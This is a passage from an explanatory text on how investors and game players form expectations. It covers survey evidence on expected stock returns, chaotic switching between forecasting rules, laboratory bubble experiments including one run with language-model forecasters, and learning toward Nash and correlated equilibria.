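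With moderate risk aversion, the model explains up to nearly half of the premium. Part of this comes from volatility, which raises the average dividend yield. For example, if the price–dividend ratio is 50 half of the time and 200 the other half, the dividend yield averages 1.25 per cent a quarter. If the ratio stayed at its average of 125, the yield would be only 0.8 per cent. The model can match the whole premium with risk aversion of 80. People this risk-averse would give up more than a third of one per cent of their consumption to avoid a coin toss that raises or lowers it by 1 per cent. Even with risk aversion this high, rational expectations would produce less than a quarter of the premium.

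Adam and colleagues also checked whether investors could discover that their beliefs were wrong. In actual US data, none of the checks rejected the model investors' beliefs about how prices behave. In data generated by the model, the mistakes were hard to detect when risk aversion was 80. In a version with risk aversion of 5 that came close to passing the joint test, two of the checks detected the mistake in more than half of 15-year samples and in at least 85 per cent of 85-year samples. An investor who ran those two checks would have good reason to change the forecasting rule.

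### What investors say they expect

Several successful models explain stock prices while keeping rational expectations. In the habit model of John Campbell and John Cochrane, people tolerate less risk when their consumption falls towards the level they are used to. In a recession they hold shares only if they expect high returns, so prices fall until expected returns are high enough. In the long-run-risk model of Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron, investors worry about small but lasting changes in economic growth, and pay less for shares when these risks increase. Both models explain why low returns follow high prices, and imply that investors expect those low returns.

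Adam and Nagel explain that price data can't show whether stocks are cheap because people demand a large reward for risk or because they are too pessimistic, since returns will be high afterwards in either case. Survey data can distinguish between these explanations. NBER's *The Return of Survey Expectations* describes work by Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer, who found that investors expect high returns after returns have been high. Actual returns over the following year were, if anything, lower than usual. Investors' answers were also strongly negatively correlated with the expected returns that standard rational models imply.

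Adam, Marcet and Beutel (2017), in *Stock Price Booms and Expected Capital Gains*, studied expected price changes alone. When the price–dividend ratio is high, later price growth tends to be low, but survey respondents expect too much growth. This gap between expected and actual growth appeared at every forecast horizon they examined, from one to ten years, and was too large for rational expectations to explain.

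The simple formula for learning about price growth matches only part of this evidence. At a price-dividend ratio of 197, investors expect price growth of 0.5 per cent and a dividend yield of 0.51 per cent. At 324, they expect price growth of 0.7 per cent and a yield of 0.31 per cent. The total is 1.01 per cent in both cases because investors who don't care about risk bid the price up until the expected return falls to the minimum they will accept. Investors will expect a higher total return in a boom only if something also makes them demand one. In the model of Adam, Marcet and Beutel, optimistic investors expect shares to make up more of their future wealth, so they feel more exposed to the stock market and demand a higher return.

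The survey pattern is weaker if economists subtract the interest rate from expected returns, since interest rates also tend to be high in booms. The return investors expect above the interest rate rises only slightly with stock prices, if at all, whereas in the habit model it falls.

### Are the answers adjusted for risk?

Cochrane has suggested an explanation that would preserve rational expectations. People may give more weight to outcomes that would hurt them more, and report the weighted average as their forecast. Suppose a stock is equally likely to gain 30 per cent or lose 15 per cent, so the average return is 7.5 per cent. An investor who dreads the loss might act as if the chance of a gain were only 38 per cent, and forecast a return of about 2 per cent.

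Adam, Matveev and Nagel (2020), in *Do Survey Expectations of Stock Returns Reflect Risk Adjustments?*, tested whether investors' survey answers are adjusted for risk, using a prediction that holds for almost any preferences or beliefs. If investors can trade freely, expected returns that are fully adjusted for risk must equal the risk-free interest rate, or investors would want to buy or sell shares. Fully adjusted answers should therefore match the yield on government bonds, apart from random errors. In surveys of private investors, professional investors, economists and companies' finance chiefs, expected stock returns were on average 1 to 5 percentage points above that yield. The result was similar for wealthy investors and for comparisons with mortgage rates, which matters because investors who can't borrow cheaply might have a higher interest rate in mind.

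A milder adjustment would not lower people's answers all the way to the interest rate, but it would still make them too pessimistic. The average survey forecast was in fact close to the average actual return. Private investors were too pessimistic in early 2009 but too optimistic in the late 1990s, and someone who always exaggerates the chance of bad outcomes would not be too optimistic. Adam, Matveev and Nagel concede that weights on good and bad outcomes could fit any set of answers if the weights changed freely over time. To defend rational expectations this way, economists would need weights that also explain asset prices.

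### Learning from one's own lifetime

The survey evidence shows that investors make predictable errors, but it doesn't show that they learn only from prices. *Experiences, Expectations, and Asset Prices* (Nagel 2026) reviews a model in which people learn almost as a statistician would, but give too much weight to what has happened in their own lifetimes. Suppose people simply average the stock returns of their adult years. If returns in one year are 40 percentage points below average, someone with ten years of experience lowers their forecast by about 3.6 points, and someone with 40 years by about 1 point.

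Malmendier, Pouzo and Vanasco (2016), in *Asset Pricing with Experience Effects*, derive predictions about who owns shares. Young people react more strongly to a crash and want to hold fewer shares than older people do, so the average age of shareholders rises. A boom has the opposite effect. When a shock makes the generations disagree more, they also trade more. US survey data on household finances fit these predictions.

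Learning from experience never ends, because new investors keep replacing those who remember earlier events. Nagel and Xu (2019), in *Asset Pricing with Fading Memory*, represent the whole population by one investor who learns about dividend growth and gradually forgets old data. After years of good growth, the investor expects too much, prices are high, and later returns are low. The investor's expected reward for taking risk hardly changes, although the reward an outside statistician would calculate varies a great deal. Chicago Booth, Nagel's business school, applies the argument to the financial crisis of 2008–09. On this account, people were unwilling to pay much for shares because recent experience had made them pessimistic about companies' prospects. In the habit model, by contrast, they expected high returns but were too afraid to buy.

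Forecasts of company profits support this version of learning. Adam and Nagel report that stock analysts' forecasts of earnings or dividend growth account for much of the movement in US share prices relative to earnings or dividends. Learning about prices, however, more easily explains why people expect high returns just after prices have risen. Adam and Nagel think that economists may need elements of both. They also note that surveys of private investors don't ask about company profits, so nobody knows whether ordinary shareholders agree with the analysts.

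### Whose expectations set the price

Defenders of rational expectations have better grounds for doubting that survey answers guide large investments. People who report higher expected returns do hold more of their wealth in shares, but the difference is much smaller than standard portfolio theory predicts. Careless answers explain part of this gap, and the link is closer among investors who trade actively and are confident in their beliefs. Average expectations also move with flows into stock funds, so the answers contain real information, but we can't tell from them how much the respondents influence prices.

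*Beliefs and Stock Market Fluctuations* (Thesmar and Verner, 2026) provides the most favourable new evidence for the defence. It collects an equity research firm's forecasts of stock returns from 1956 to 2024. The firm expected high returns when share prices were low relative to earnings, lowered its forecasts after prices had risen, and on the whole predicted later returns correctly. Investors in the habit and long-run-risk models behave the same way. Private investors, and the professional forecasters in other surveys, showed little of this pattern or showed the opposite.

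Thesmar and Verner interpret the difference with a model in which some investors are close to rational and others extrapolate from past returns. The rational ones expect the true average return. The others add a fraction μ of the latest return to it. If the extrapolators make up a share s of the market, and investors as a group require a fixed average return to hold all the shares, then

true expected return = normal return − s × μ × latest return.

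If half of the market extrapolates with μ = 0.2, Thesmar and Verner's equation puts the true expected return 2 percentage points below normal after a return of 20 per cent. The rational investors know this and hold fewer shares, while the extrapolators expect a return 2 points above normal and hold more. An earlier paper, *X-CAPM* by Barberis, Greenwood and colleagues, also models trade between rational investors and extrapolators.

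These models include some rational investors but don't assume that the market as a whole has rational expectations. As in the crop market, the rational investors can forecast well only if they know how the others forecast.

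## Switching between simple forecasting rules, in theory and in the laboratory

In Thesmar and Verner's model, the share of investors who extrapolate from past returns never changes. In practice, people who lose money with one forecasting rule may switch to one that has been doing better. In *A Rational Route to Randomness*, Brock and Hommes (1997) found that when people choose rules this way, prices can fluctuate forever without outside shocks, even though everyone has a sensible reason for each choice.

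### Paying for a better forecast

One example is a crop market in which suppliers plant a season ahead. Each season, they either use last season's price as a free forecast or pay for a perfect one. The perfect forecast has to account for what the suppliers using last season's price will do, so it requires knowing everyone else's beliefs. This is one reason to assume it is expensive.

Suppliers who misjudge the price plant too much or too little. With straight-line supply, this costs them s/2 times the square of their forecast error, where s is how much more they supply when they expect the price to be one unit higher. Suppliers look at how well each rule paid last season, and the share that buys the perfect forecast for the next season is

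share = 1/(1 + e^(−β(G − C))).

Here G is how much the perfect forecast would have saved a naive supplier last season, and C is the fee. This is a logit formula, which economists use when better options attract more people but not everyone picks the best one. The intensity of choice, β, measures how strongly suppliers respond to differences in profit. If the perfect forecast would have earned 0.2 more after the fee, 55 per cent of suppliers buy it when β is 1 and 73 per cent when β is 5.

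Hommes (2005), in *Heterogeneous Agent Models*, illustrates the model with a supply slope of 1.35, a demand slope of 0.5 and a fee of 1. The feedback coefficient α is therefore −2.7, so prices would explode quickly if all suppliers had naive expectations. The table follows this market with β = 5, starting from a price 0.05 above equilibrium, when only 0.7 per cent of suppliers buy the forecast.

| Season | Price minus equilibrium price | Saving from a perfect forecast | Share buying it for next season |
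|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.13 | 0.02 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 1.4% |
| 3 | −0.89 | 1.03 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.46 | 1.22 | 75% |
| 5 | −0.10 | 0.21 | 1.9% |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 1.0% |
| 7 | −0.66 | 0.56 | 10% |
| 8 | 1.26 | 2.48 | 99.9% |
| 9 | −0.001 | 1.07 | 59% |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 0.00 | 0.7% |

Near the equilibrium, the two forecasts are almost the same, so hardly anyone pays for the perfect one. But when nearly everyone uses the free, naive forecast, each swing in the price is more than twice as large as the one before. By season 3 the perfect forecast would have saved slightly more than its fee, and half of the suppliers buy it. These suppliers plant less when the price will be low and more when it will be high, which brings the price back towards equilibrium. The free forecast then works well again, and suppliers stop buying the perfect one.

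### Why faster switching can make prices chaotic

The second swing in the table goes further than the first, to 1.26, so almost every supplier buys the forecast. The price then lands almost exactly on its equilibrium value and stays within 0.1 of it for another seven seasons, whereas the calm after the first swing ended almost at once. How long a calm period lasts depends on how close the price came to equilibrium, which depends on exactly how far the last swing went before suppliers reacted.

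Small differences in the starting price therefore grow large. If the starting price had been 0.06 above equilibrium instead of 0.05, the price in season 4 would have been 0.09 above equilibrium instead of 0.46. Mathematicians call such a system chaotic. It contains no randomness, but its path never repeats, and nobody can predict it far ahead without knowing the starting point exactly. Brock and Hommes proved that this happens for a large set of values of β. Their proof uses the fact that the price moves away from equilibrium when it is close and back towards it when it is far away.

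When β is low, the price is stable because many suppliers buy the forecast even when it isn't worth the fee. In Hommes's example, the price settles if at least 31 per cent of suppliers buy the forecast at equilibrium, which they do as long as β is below about 0.77. The market therefore becomes less stable as suppliers respond more strongly to profit. In the limiting case, where every supplier always picks whichever rule has just done better, they would all buy the forecast after the same large swing. The price would then return exactly to equilibrium and stay there until a disturbance, however small, started the next round of swings.

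The result depends on the fee. If the perfect forecast were free, at least half of the suppliers would always use it and the price would converge for any β. Suppliers who pay for the perfect forecast also make the free forecast more accurate for everyone else. The naive suppliers survive because, after the fee is deducted, they earn more than the paying suppliers most of the time. Milton Friedman had argued in 1953 that rational traders would earn more than irrational ones and so drive them out of the market.

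Stability also depends on which rules are available. Branch (2002), in *Local convergence properties of a cobweb model with rationally heterogeneous expectations*, added adaptive expectations as another free rule. If that rule gives enough weight to older prices, it can stabilise a market that is unstable when people choose only between naive and perfect forecasts. Since averaging a few past prices takes little effort, the chaotic case depends on suppliers overlooking a fairly obvious alternative.

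### Six forecasters and a share worth 60

Theory alone can't show which rules people would choose. Lucas suggested in 1986 that economists should treat claims about which equilibria people will reach "as an experimentally testable hypothesis", in a passage quoted by Hommes (2018) in *Behavioral & experimental macroeconomics and policy analysis*. Learning-to-forecast experiments test such claims directly. Participants only forecast a price, and they earn more the closer they get. A computer makes all the resulting trades, so bad trading decisions can't be mistaken for bad forecasts.

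Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues describe one of the most striking of these experiments in *Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments* (2008). Six people in each market advised imaginary pension funds for 50 periods. The share paid an average dividend of 3 per period and the interest rate was 5 per cent, so its fundamental value, which is what the dividends alone are worth, was 3/0.05 = 60. The computer set the price at

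price = (average forecast of next period's price + 3)/1.05.

Participants knew the dividend and the interest rate, so they could have worked out the share's value of 60. They knew that higher forecasts meant more demand for the share. They did not know the price equation, how many others were forecasting, or what they expected. A forecast that missed by 7 or more earned nothing.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, recalculated the results. They define a bubble as a price above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods in a row. Five of the six groups produced one. The highest price in each group averaged about 790 across all six. Bubbles took about 16 periods to peak and about three more to lose half their height.

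Rational expectations do allow one kind of bubble in this market. Investors will accept a price of 160 if they expect 165 next period, because the gain of 5 and the dividend of 3 together give a return of 5 per cent. In such a bubble, the part of the price above 60 must grow by exactly 5 per cent each period. In four of the five bubbles it grew significantly faster, so those four were not rational bubbles.

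Naive forecasts, which repeat the latest price, can't explain the swings either. If everyone forecasts 500, the price is only 479, so naive forecasts bring it slowly back to 60. The price keeps rising only if forecasts exceed the last price by more than the new price falls short of them, as when people chase a trend. Suppose all six participants forecast the last known price plus γ times its latest change. Swings around 60 then grow if α × γ is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. Since α is 1/1.05, the threshold for γ is 1.05. In the experiments, the swings stopped growing only when forecasts reached 1,000, the highest the computer would accept. Participants learned of this limit only by trying to exceed it.

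### Changing only the sign of the feedback

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, tested whether the direction of the feedback makes the difference. They compared a crop market with an asset market that were otherwise almost identical:

crop price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast) + shock

asset price = (20/21) × (3 + average forecast) + shock

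Both markets have an equilibrium price of 60, and the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.5. The feedback coefficient is −0.95 in one and +0.95 in the other, so naive forecasts would converge in both. Participants forecast one period ahead for 50 periods. According to a 2004 working paper on the experiment, *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, the 78 participants, mostly students, were in six groups with negative feedback and seven with positive feedback.

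In the crop markets, prices swung widely for a few periods and then stayed close to 60, in most groups well before the tenth period. In the asset markets, participants usually agreed with each other after a single period, but on the wrong price. The price moved slowly up and down around 60, and in two groups it was unclear whether it would ever settle there.

Their forecast errors explain why. If everyone expects a price of 70, the crop price is 50.5, and an error of almost 20 gives them a strong reason to change their forecasts. In the asset market, the same forecast leads to a price of 69.5, an error of only 0.5. Participants in both kinds of market earned close to the maximum, so those in the asset markets lost almost nothing by making the same mistake. Trend-chasing also does badly in the crop market, where expecting a rise causes a fall, but does well in an asset market as long as others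 chase the same trend.

Least-squares learning predicts that both kinds of market eventually converge, since α is below 1 in each, but that the asset market converges very slowly. People who averaged past prices would still have about four fifths of their initial error after 50 periods. Their forecasts would move steadily towards 60, whereas prices in the experiment overshot it and turned back. The experiment therefore supports the theory about which market is easier to learn, but is evidence against averaging as a description of how people forecast in the asset market.

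Even with negative feedback, prices did not always settle in other laboratory crop markets, where supply responded much more strongly to expected prices, as Hommes (2017) notes in *From self-fulfilling mistakes to behavioral learning equilibria*. Least-squares learners would reach the equilibrium in those markets too, according to Bray and Savin's theorem.

### Four rules that compete

Markets with identical rules can behave differently. In an experiment that Hommes and colleagues published in 2005, seven groups faced the same asset market, with forecasts capped at 100 and a computerised trader that always forecast 60. In two groups, the price slowly approached 60. In two others it oscillated throughout, and in another two it oscillated widely at first and then settled down. In the seventh group, the price was fairly steady until one participant, who had been forecasting about 55, entered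 5.25, probably by leaving out a digit.

*Evolutionary Selection of Individual Expectations and Aggregate Outcomes in Asset Pricing Experiments* (Anufriev and Hommes, 2012) explains all these patterns with one model. Anufriev and Hommes started from the rules that participants seemed to use. For 63 of the 84 people in the 2005 experiment, a simple formula based on the last price, the last price change and their own previous forecast described their forecasts well. The model has four such rules. The last column of the table shows what each rule forecasts when the last price was 66, the one before it 63, the average price so far 62 and the adaptive rule's previous forecast 62.

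| Rule | Forecast | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.65 × last price + 0.35 × previous forecast | 64.6 |
| Weak trend | last price + 0.4 × last change | 67.2 |
| Strong trend | last price + 1.3 × last change | 69.9 |
| Anchor and adjust | midpoint of average and last price + last change | 67.0 |

Each rule's score is minus its latest squared error, plus 0.7 times its previous score, so older errors gradually count for less. Each period, 90 per cent of people keep their rule, and the rest choose using the same kind of logit formula as in the crop market, with β = 0.4.

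Which rule spreads depends on how the price moves early on. If the price starts out stable, the adaptive rule forecasts well, more people adopt it, and their forecasts keep the price stable. If the price starts with a strong trend, more people adopt the strong-trend rule, and their forecasts extend the trend. That rule forecasts badly at the turning point, so people switch to anchor-and-adjust, which predicts that prices will return towards their average. In the groups whose oscillations faded, the adaptive rule became dominant once the swings were small enough. In the model, more than 90 per cent of people in one of the 2008 bubbles use the strong-trend rule by period 25, and most of them abandon it after the price reaches its ceiling.

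Anufriev and Hommes tested the model on 20 markets, including the six from 2008. A constant forecast of the fundamental value was by far the worst predictor in every market for which they published the comparison. When they fitted the three switching parameters to each market, the model predicted next period's price better than any single rule in 19 of the 20. They also fitted it to the first 43 periods and used it to predict the rest. On average it did better than a purely statistical model with the same number of parameters, although in oscillating markets its predictions could rise and fall at different times from actual prices.

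This is a good fit, but the test was not very demanding. Anufriev and Hommes took the rules from participants in 14 of the same 20 markets. In most of their comparisons, the model also received the actual prices up to the latest period before it predicted the next one, so its mistakes could not build up. It is more persuasive that the same four rules also describe the 2008 bubbles, which came from different participants and reached prices ten times as high.

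### Can a central bank calm the forecasters?

A central bank can weaken the feedback that makes trend-chasing successful. In the small inflation model used earlier for interest-rate pegs, the feedback coefficient is 1.1 minus 0.1 times the bank's response to expected inflation. A response of 1.5 satisfies the Taylor principle and gives a coefficient of 0.95, which is low enough for inflation to settle when people learn from averages. But if everyone uses the strong-trend rule, with γ = 1.3, swings in inflation die out only if the coefficient is below 0.77, which requires a response of more than 3.3.

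Tiziana Assenza and co-authors tested interest-rate rules in a laboratory economy where people made the forecasts, and found that a rule that responded aggressively to inflation stabilised those forecasts. Hommes concludes more generally that policy should add negative feedback, so that people have less reason to coordinate on a trend. This agrees with the advice of Orphanides and Williams, who assumed a quite different kind of learning. How strong the response has to be depends on how strongly people extrapolate, which a central bank can't infer directly from a laboratory experiment with students.

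### Language models in the same market

Saxena and colleagues put 15 large language models into the 2008 asset market in place of the people. Each market had six agents and ran for 50 periods, with instructions as close as possible to the original ones. The agents could see all past prices and their own last two answers. Earlier studies had mostly found that language models produce fewer bubbles than people do, or none. These are the results when all six agents in a market used the same model:

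| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| A bubble in every run | o3, o3-mini, OLMO3-7B-Think, Qwen3-14B |
| A bubble in 40% of runs | Qwen3-32B |
| No bubble, but mostly biased forecasts | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o Mini, Gemma3-27B, OLMO3-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
| Price at or very near 60 | GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash |

Bubbles came mainly from models of middling ability. The weaker ones did not extrapolate strongly enough to start one, and the strongest ones worked out the fundamental value. When Saxena and colleagues switched off the reasoning mode of Qwen3-14B, its bubbles disappeared. With reasoning on, this model came closest to the human results, though its bubbles formed in about 7 periods, compared with 16 for humans, and took longer to burst. Developers have released stronger models since, so the table describes only these 15 models.

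Mixing the models made the outcome much harder to predict. One market combined Qwen3-14B and OLMO3-7B-Think, which always formed bubbles on their own, with Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5 Mini, Gemma3-27B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which never did. Of 50 runs that differed only in their random numbers, about half produced a bubble, some only after 25 calm periods.

To see why the stronger models failed to hold the price at 60, Saxena and colleagues placed GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash in separate markets, each with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both models began by forecasting 60, but they earned less than they could have, so they switched to following the trend. This was sensible for the same reason that a single supplier in a naive crop market should not forecast the equilibrium price. GPT-5 Mini blended the two approaches for a while, which slowed the bubbles. Gemini-3-Flash forecast what the other agents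 would forecast. It earned 536 points per period, against 388 for the Qwen agents in its market and 320 for GPT-5 Mini in the other, but the bubbles in its market rose and burst faster. A perfect forecaster would have earned 1,300, so even Gemini-3-Flash's expectations were far from rational.

Some of the models' training data may have included the original experiment. When asked about it, all three models that found the price of 60 gave answers that suggested familiarity with it, and Gemini-3-Flash sometimes cited the price equation, which it had not been given. Saxena and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, because no model could report how high the human bubbles went. The results for o3 support their view, since it identified the experiment and still produced bubbles. But it is hard to tell whether the three successful models would have done as well in a market that was not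 in their training data.

### Objections to the experiments

Most participants are students who have never seen the market before, and a professional might learn from the first crash. But the 2021 study *Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles*, by Anita Kopányi-Peuker and Matthias Weber, found that bubbles still form when participants have experience. The small size of the groups is a more obvious weakness. With six forecasters, one determined optimist can start a trend, and a typing error of 50 moves the price by about 8, compared with less than 0.5 when there are 100 forecasters. Researchers in Amsterdam have since run such markets with up to 100 people, and large bubbles still formed.

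The objection about time horizons is stronger. In the 2008 market, investors hold the share for one period, so almost all of its value to them comes from its selling price. *Asset price volatility and investment horizons* (Anufriev, Chernulich and Tuinstra, 2021) varied the horizon. With short horizons, participants coordinated on trends and large bubbles could form, but such bubbles did not appear with longer ones. This is consistent with the feedback coefficient, since a rise of one unit in the expected selling price is worth only 1/1.05¹⁰, or about 0.61, today to investors who plan to sell after ten periods. The 2008 results therefore apply more to markets dominated by short-term traders than to those where most people buy shares for their retirement.

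Finally, participants don't know the equation that sets the price, whereas rational expectations assumes they do. Knowing it would help them only if they also knew what the others would forecast. One participant in the 2005 experiment predicted exactly 60 for the first four periods. The others expected less, so the price was well below 60, and the participant began to follow the trend instead. Gemini-3-Flash did the same among the Qwen agents, even though it seemed to know the equation.

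## Learning in games and in pricing by algorithms

In the laboratory markets, each participant's best forecast depended on what the others forecast. Game theory studies such situations in general. Its main prediction is Nash equilibrium, in which every player's strategy is a best reply to the strategies the others actually use. The rational expectations price in the crop market is an example. If all suppliers plant for a price of 8, the price is 8, and no supplier could gain by planting a different amount.

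Like rational expectations, Nash equilibrium assumes that people choose well given their beliefs and that their beliefs about each other are correct. Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, calls these assumptions "heroic". The usual defence of the assumption that beliefs are correct is that players who meet repeatedly will learn what to expect.

### Fictitious play

The learning rule that game theorists have studied most is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. Players forecast an opponent's next action from how often the opponent has chosen each action so far, and play the best reply to that forecast. This is the counterpart of averaging past prices in the crop market. With two actions, heads and tails, the formula in *Belief Learning*, an encyclopedia entry, amounts to

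forecast of heads = (k × initial forecast + number of heads so far)/(k + number of rounds so far),

where k measures how much weight players give to their initial forecast.

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins a dollar from the mismatcher if the coins agree and loses a dollar if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability, because an opponent could exploit any other probabilities. Suppose k is 1, the matcher's initial forecast of heads is 40 per cent, and the mismatcher's is 60 per cent.

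| Round | Matcher's forecast of heads | Mismatcher's forecast of heads | Matcher plays | Mismatcher plays | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | Tails | Tails | Matcher |
| 2 | 20% | 30% | Tails | Heads | Mismatcher |
| 3 | 47% | 20% | Tails | Heads | Mismatcher |
| 4 | 60% | 15% | Heads | Heads | Matcher |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | Heads | Heads | Matcher |
| 6 | 73% | 43% | Heads | Heads | Matcher |
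| 7 | 77% | 51% | Heads | Tails | Mismatcher |

The matcher plays tails 3 times in a row, then heads 7 times, tails 11 times and heads 15 times. Each run is four rounds longer than the last but makes up a smaller share of all the rounds so far. The frequency of heads therefore converges to one half, and is within about one percentage point of it after 10,000 rounds. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that frequencies converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

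The players' behaviour is still nothing like the equilibrium. In the first 36 rounds the matcher switches only three times, so an opponent who expected the matcher to repeat its last action would nearly always be right.

In other games even the frequencies fail to converge. Lloyd Shapley's 1964 example is essentially rock-paper-scissors in which a win earns 1 and a tie or a loss earns 0. Under fictitious play, each run of the same action eventually lasts about 2.1 times as long as the one before. The latest run therefore always makes up a large share of the record, and the frequencies keep swinging.

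### Players who consider whole strategies

In fictitious play, each player assumes the opponent chooses each action with a fixed probability, which is false while the opponent is also learning. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players with much richer beliefs. Before an infinitely repeated game begins, each player assigns probabilities to the opponent's possible strategies, each of which specifies what to do after every possible history. Players choose a best reply to these beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule as they observe play.

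Suppose a player thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the opponent alternates between heads and tails, and a 99 per cent chance that the opponent tosses a fair coin. Each round that fits the alternating pattern doubles the odds that the opponent is alternating. If the opponent does alternate, the player is 91 per cent sure of it after ten rounds and 99.99 per cent sure after twenty.

Kalai and Lehrer proved that if each player gives positive probability, however small, to the strategy the opponent is actually using, players learn to predict each other's actions, and play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The result also holds under a weaker condition, that players give positive probability to every set of outcomes that has a positive probability of occurring.

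The repeated game usually has many more equilibria than a single round. Two patient firms, for example, may keep their prices high because each expects a price war if it undercuts the other. The theorem doesn't show which equilibrium players will reach. Players may also remain wrong about the results of actions they never take, as in a self-confirming equilibrium.

### Why open-minded beliefs may not be enough

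Giving a little probability to everything does not easily satisfy the theorem's condition, because there are too many possible strategies for any player to learn to predict them all. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that even for a restricted set of strategies, beliefs that seem broad tend to exclude the strategies that the players themselves will choose.

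In matching pennies, for example, if the matcher's strategy doesn't involve randomising, the mismatcher can win every round by working out what the matcher will do and showing the opposite side. This counter-strategy is hardly more complicated than the matcher's own, so a matcher with open-minded beliefs should consider it possible. But a matcher who could learn to recognise it would switch strategies to stop losing, so the original strategy would not have been a best reply. The original strategy can be optimal only if the matcher is practically certain that the mismatcher will not respond in this way.

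In such games, limiting the strategies by their complexity doesn't help. If each player believes the other remembers at most the last five rounds, each can learn to predict any such opponent, but the best reply requires remembering more than five rounds. Each player therefore uses a strategy that the other has ruled out.

Nachbar claims only that open-mindedness can't guarantee successful learning. If players do learn to predict each other, their initial beliefs must already have been partly coordinated. Bray and Kreps's work on rational learning in markets raised the same difficulty. Norman (2022) replies in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not every strategy in some broad set. Under this weaker requirement, rational players can learn an equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games,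 where players gain by choosing compatible actions.

### No universal rule for reaching Nash equilibrium

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no rule in a large class leads players to Nash equilibrium in every game. These rules are uncoupled, meaning that each player's adjustment depends on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on other players' payoffs. Most learning rules are uncoupled, since people can see what others do more easily than why they do it.

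The theorem covers rules in which strategies change smoothly in continuous time, without randomness, and in which small errors near the equilibrium should die out at a steady rate. No uncoupled rule of this kind converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with only one equilibrium. The proof doesn't assume that players try to increase their payoffs.

One of the two examples in the proof is a game with three players in a circle, each of whom chooses between two actions and wants to do the opposite of the next player. If the payoffs are symmetric, all three randomise in equilibrium, choosing each action with a probability of 50 per cent. A small change in player 3's payoffs alters only player 1's equilibrium probability, perhaps from 50 to 51 per cent, because player 3's willingness to randomise depends on player 1's behaviour.

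Player 1 doesn't know player 3's payoffs, so an uncoupled rule must adjust player 1's play in the same way in both games. To stay at the equilibrium of the second game, the rule must leave player 1 at 51 per cent when the others are at 50. It must then do the same in the first game, where 51 per cent is a mistake. The same is true of the other two players, so nobody's own error shrinks by itself. The growth rates of small errors add up to zero, so they can't all be negative.

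The theorem doesn't rule out learning in particular kinds of game, such as zero-sum games, where players can deduce their opponent's payoffs from their own. It therefore doesn't contradict the convergence results for the crop market. Hart and Mas-Colell show in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a Nash equilibrium whenever the game has one in which nobody randomises.

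### What simple learning can reach

Simple learning rules can lead players in every finite game to a correlated equilibrium, a weaker concept than Nash equilibrium that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions from which no player would want to deviate after learning only their own action. For example, suppose two drivers approach a crossing, and each wants to go first but also to avoid a crash. A traffic light shows green to one and red to the other, and each driver is equally likely to get green. A driver who sees green expects the other to stop, so going is the best choice, while a driver who sees red expects the other to go and should stop. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' actions are independent.

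Players can learn such an equilibrium without a traffic light. In *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000), Hart and Mas-Colell proposed a rule called regret matching. Players calculate how much more they would have earned by replacing their latest action with a different one every time they used it. They then switch to each better alternative with a probability proportional to this regret, and otherwise repeat their latest action.

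Suppose the matcher has played 20 rounds and has just shown heads. In the 10 rounds in which the matcher showed heads, the opponent showed heads 3 times and tails 7 times, so the matcher lost a net 4 dollars. Showing tails in those rounds would have won a net 4 dollars. The regret is the difference of 8 dollars averaged over all 20 rounds, or 0.4 dollars per round. The rule divides this regret by a fixed number to get the probability of switching, and the number is large enough to leave some chance of repeating the action. If it is 4, the matcher switches to tails with a probability of 10 per cent.

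If all players use this rule, then with probability one the frequencies of their combined actions converge to the set of correlated equilibria. The frequencies need not converge to any single equilibrium, and players may keep changing their actions. Convergence is possible partly because everyone reacts to the same history, which coordinates their actions much as a traffic light would. In *Uncoupled Dynamics*, Hart and Mas-Colell sum up the two results by suggesting that some coordination must come either from the equilibrium concept or from the way players learn.

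Players in the basic version see everyone's past actions and know their own payoff table. In *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell obtained a similar result for players who know only their available actions and the payoffs they have received, and may not know how many opponents they have.

### Firms that ignore their rivals

Players may also misunderstand the game itself. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced Berk–Nash equilibrium in 2016 for players who consider only a limited set of models, all of which may be wrong. The suppliers who tracked fuel but not fertiliser were in a similar position. In equilibrium, each player chooses the best action according to a model that fits the resulting data at least as well as any other in the set. Nash equilibrium is the special case in which players' models are correct and they learn enough to act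 on them correctly.

This kind of mistake can raise prices. Suppose two firms have no production costs, and each one's sales are

sales = 12 − 2 × own price + rival's price.

In the one-shot Nash equilibrium, both firms charge 4. If they acted as a monopoly, they would charge 6. Suppose each firm ignores its rival and estimates sales from its own price alone. If the firms vary their prices independently, each correctly estimates that raising its price by 1 reduces its sales by 2, and both still end up charging 4.

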